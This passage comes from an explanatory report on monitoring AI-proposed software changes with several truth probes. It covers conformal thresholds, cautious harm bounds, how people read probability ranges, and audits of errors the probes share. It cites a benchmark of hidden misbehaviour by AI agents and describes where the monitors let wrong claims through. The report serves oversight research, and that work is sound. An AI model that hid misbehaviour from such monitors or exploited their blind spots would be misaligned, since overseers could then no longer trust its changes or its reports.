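Recording the lowest and highest outputs would take almost no extra work, since the monitor has already computed them. But some layers are worse candidates than others. Poulis and colleagues found that early layers can get negated sentences backwards, so including one would widen the range for a known and avoidable reason. The outputs may also need calibration before they can be reported as probabilities. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, often score a response with a difference rather than a probability. They ask the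 model whether it was truthful, then subtract the probe's score for the answer "No" from its score for "Yes".

Their most powerful probe is a small transformer that reads all six layers and many tokens at once. On a benchmark of hidden misbehaviour by AI agents, it reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best text-based monitor that was given only the agents' actions. Because the probe learns how to combine the layers, it produces no separate result for each layer that could be reported. Overseers could still train several such probes on different data and compare them. They would also still need a threshold for flagging actions. A threshold with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 100 of every 10,000 honest actions.

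Conformal prediction sets such a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. Suppose overseers want to accept at most 30% of wrong answers and have probe scores for nine known wrong answers. They set the threshold at the seventh-lowest score and accept only answers that score above it. The nine scores divide the number line into ten gaps, including the two outer ones. If a new wrong answer comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to fall into any gap, and only three of the ten are above the threshold. The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the probe, but with a poor probe the threshold will also reject many correct answers.

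Azizian and colleagues tested what happens when the new answers come from a different source. They trained probes on six tasks and tested them on the seventh, aiming to accept at most 30% of wrong answers. The table gives averages over the tests and the 80th percentile, which a fifth of the test tasks exceed.

| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted (mean) | Wrong answers accepted (80th percentile) | Correct answers accepted (mean) |
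|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Multi-task conformal | 9% | 23% | 24% |

Standard conformal prediction met the target on average but missed it badly on some tasks. The multi-task version, which allows for differences between tasks, stayed well below the limit. But it accepted only about a quarter of the correct answers, so a gate using it would stop or escalate most good changes.

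Conformal prediction controls an error rate over many claims, while a range describes how much the probes disagree about a single claim. Overseers could combine them, because conformal prediction works with any score, including the lowest output of several probes. They would calibrate a threshold and pass only the claims whose lowest output exceeds it. The guarantee would still require labelled claims that resemble the new ones.

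### Acting on a cautious bound

Some researchers want AI systems to block an action if any plausible theory predicts too much harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical committee whose members hold different theories of the world. All the theories fit the data equally well, and one of them is correct. If the correct member is in a minority, the committee's average may understate the danger. But the committee's highest estimate of harm is never below the correct one.

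For the software change, the harm is that the claim is false. The two probes put the probability of this at 0.75 and 0.25, so the cautious bound is 0.75, which is 1 minus the lower probability of the claim. A gate that stops any change whose bound is above 1/3 makes the same choices between approving and blocking as Gamma-maximin. It would stop all 1,500 changes that the website's gate escalates.

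Bengio and colleagues also consider how plausible each theory is. They multiply each theory's posterior probability (its probability given the data) by the harm it predicts, and use the predicted harm of the theory with the largest product as the bound.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

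Here the second theory has the largest product, so the bound is 0.20. The weighted average of the predictions is 0.14, and the highest prediction is 0.50.

The proof that this eventually works is short. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory, $\tilde\tau$ the theory with the largest product, and $h$ the predicted harm. By the choice of $\tilde\tau$,

$$P(\tilde\tau \mid D)\, h(\tilde\tau) \ \ge\ P(\tau^* \mid D)\, h(\tau^*)$$

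With enough data $D$, the true theory has the highest posterior probability, so $P(\tau^* \mid D) \ge P(\tilde\tau \mid D)$. The inequality can then hold only if $h(\tilde\tau) \ge h(\tau^*)$. The bound is therefore at least as high as the true probability of harm. In the table, the bound would be too low if the third theory were true and there weren't yet enough data to show it.

This version of the result assumes that the data are independent samples from one source, that the true theory is on the list with a probability above zero, and that the data can distinguish the theories. Truth probes may violate the last condition. Suppose two probes give the same outputs on every trusted label, and overseers start with a weight of 0.2 on the first and 0.8 on the second. The second probe has the larger product of weight and probability of harm (0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, against 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15), so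 the bound is its probability, 0.25. If the first probe is right, the real probability of harm is 0.75, and no number of labels on easy claims will correct the bound. The upper end of the unweighted range, 0.75, doesn't have this problem as long as one of the two probes is right. It is therefore the safer bound for hard claims, although it stops more good changes.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) later proposed training a predictor to approximate a single Bayesian posterior rather than report a range. A guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answer. For example, raising the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the odds by about 10, which adds 2.3 to the log-odds. The safety argument is relative to the posterior, so it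 doesn't cover dangers that the available evidence doesn't reveal.

### What people do with ranges

The experiment closest to a test of interval reports found no benefit from showing a range. Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, asked people to make predictions such as whether a student would pass a course. In their first experiment, with 445 participants, people who saw an AI's prediction with its probability were slightly more accurate than those who saw only the prediction. In the second, 600 participants made 40 decisions each, and those who saw a spread of probabilities didn't differ significantly in accuracy or response time from those who saw a single probability.

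However, the researchers produced the spread by making small random changes to one model's inputs, and they used the known answers to check the spread's quality. Reviewers of AI claims would see disagreement between probes, with no such assurance of its quality.

There is more research on prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers that usually come from conformal prediction and contain the correct answer with a chosen probability. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui et al., 2024) reports a preregistered trial in which 450 people classified images, emotions in online comments, or names in sentences. One group saw sets that grew when the model was less certain, another always saw the model's top three answers, and a third had no help. The first group was more accurate than the second on all three tasks (59% against 55% for emotions), but not consistently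 faster. On two of the tasks, the model's top answer alone (67% accurate for emotions) was more accurate than the people who had the model's help.

Larger prediction sets can hinder the people who use them. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) had 600 people label 16 images each, some of them distorted. On distorted images that were still easy for the model, participants who saw only its top answer were right about 90% of the time, compared with about 80% for those who saw a prediction set. On the hard distorted images, participants who saw prediction sets were the most accurate, even though the sets contained 30 to 90 labels on average. People who saw prediction sets or the model's top ten answers took slightly longer than the others.

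These results don't transfer directly to truth probes. A yes/no claim has only two possible answers, so a reviewer who sees a set containing both learns only that the system couldn't rule out either one. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that it is unclear how a guarantee about the share of sets containing the right answer relates to what decision-makers want. A range of probabilities is easier to use in a decision because reviewers can compare it with a threshold.

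Human review may be less reliable than escalation requires. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions about films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was usually wrong. In one experiment, the share of "don't know" responses fell from 35% without AI to 1% when the advice appeared automatically. With money at stake, it fell from 39% to 7%. In another experiment without stakes, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. The advice consisted of definite answers, so ranges might do less damage. Still, it would be sensible for reviewers to record their own views before seeing any probe outputs.

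### Midpoints, ignored widths and convenient ends

Reviewers may assume that the midpoint of a range is the most likely value. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviews experiments in which people judged how likely the values within a range were. Most respondents were split fairly evenly between thinking that all values were equally likely and thinking that the central ones were more likely. Only about 10% thought the ends were more likely. But if two probes give 0.25 and 0.75, this minority's interpretation best fits the probes' outputs, because neither probe gives a value in the middle.

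With two probes, a reviewer who takes the midpoint gets the equal-weighted average. With more probes, the midpoint can be worse than the average. If 20 probes give 0.9 and one gives 0.3, the midpoint is 0.6 but the average is 0.87. A simple remedy is to show reviewers each probe's output as a dot on a line, so they can see how the outputs are spread.

People may also pay little attention to how wide a range is. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) showed people an unemployment figure with a range around it. Halving or doubling the range made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was. *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020) reports that showing people a model's distribution of predictions made them agree with the model more, whatever its shape or variance.

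This may be because people had no context for judging whether the range was large, as van der Bles and colleagues suggest. A range of probabilities may be easier to judge, since probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, but this needs testing. A gate that escalates based on the range doesn't depend on the reader noticing its width. The report can also state the consequence directly, for example that one probe favours approval and another favours blocking. Fear of losing readers' trust isn't a good reason to leave the range out. In an experiment with 1,122 people, adding a numerical range didn't significantly reduce trust in the number or its source, whereas a vague verbal warning reduced trust in both.

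A harder problem is that people can choose whichever end of a range suits them. A manager who wants to release a product can quote 0.75, while a colleague who wants to delay it can quote 0.25. In two studies reviewed in the food safety guidance, about 20% of people focused on an extreme value. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes early research in which about half the respondents thought the highest number in a range was the correct one. People's motives and worldviews also affected how they read a range, although a graph of the distribution reduced this effect.

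The company can limit this by fixing the threshold and the decision rule before anyone sees the range, and by recording every override. Reporting a single number would only shift the opportunity to whoever chose the probe or set the weights, and other people would find it harder to notice.

### Audits and shared errors

Auditors of ordinary prediction models already have measures similar to an interval report. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) introduces the "viable prediction range", the range of risks predicted for one person by models that perform almost equally well. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) measures the share of people whose verdict would change under another model of similar accuracy. In a dataset on violent reoffending, that share was 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people.

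An auditor of truth probes could look for similar differences between kinds of claim. Suppose the 10,000 software changes consist of 8,000 routine changes and 2,000 security changes, and the threshold lies within the range for 400 of the routine changes and 1,100 of the security changes. The overall share is still 15%, but it is 5% for routine changes and 55% for security changes. If the company had used one probe and discarded the rest, the auditor would not have learned that over half of the security verdicts depended on the choice of probe. Keeping all the outputs also lets the auditor repeat the analysis with other thresholds.

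A range of probabilities can't reveal an error that all the probes share. Suppose five probes are each wrong about 20% of the time on hard claims. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong together on about three claims in 10,000. If half of each probe's errors came from a cause that affected all five, they would be wrong together on about 1,000. Many of these claims could have a narrow range far from the threshold, so the gate would handle them without review.

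There is some evidence that such errors are a real danger. In the experiment by Azizian and colleagues, ordinary probes accepted at least 69% of wrong answers on the worst fifth of the unfamiliar tasks. The result doesn't show how often several probes are wrong about the same answer, but probes with the same gap in their training may well fail together. The agreement that Farquhar and colleagues found between CCS and PCA also suggests that probes can share errors.

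Shared error also affects averages, so it is no reason to prefer an average to a range, but it does mean that a narrow range shouldn't be treated as proof of safety. Training the candidates on different kinds of data may help, but adding near-copies won't. The company should also use some of its reviews on randomly chosen changes that the gate has passed. Suppose these changes have an average range of 0.85 to 0.95, but only 75% of their claims are true. With reliable reviews of 100 independent changes, a test at the 5% level would detect the problem about four times out of five. These reviews would use a fifth of the monthly review budget on cases where the probes agree.
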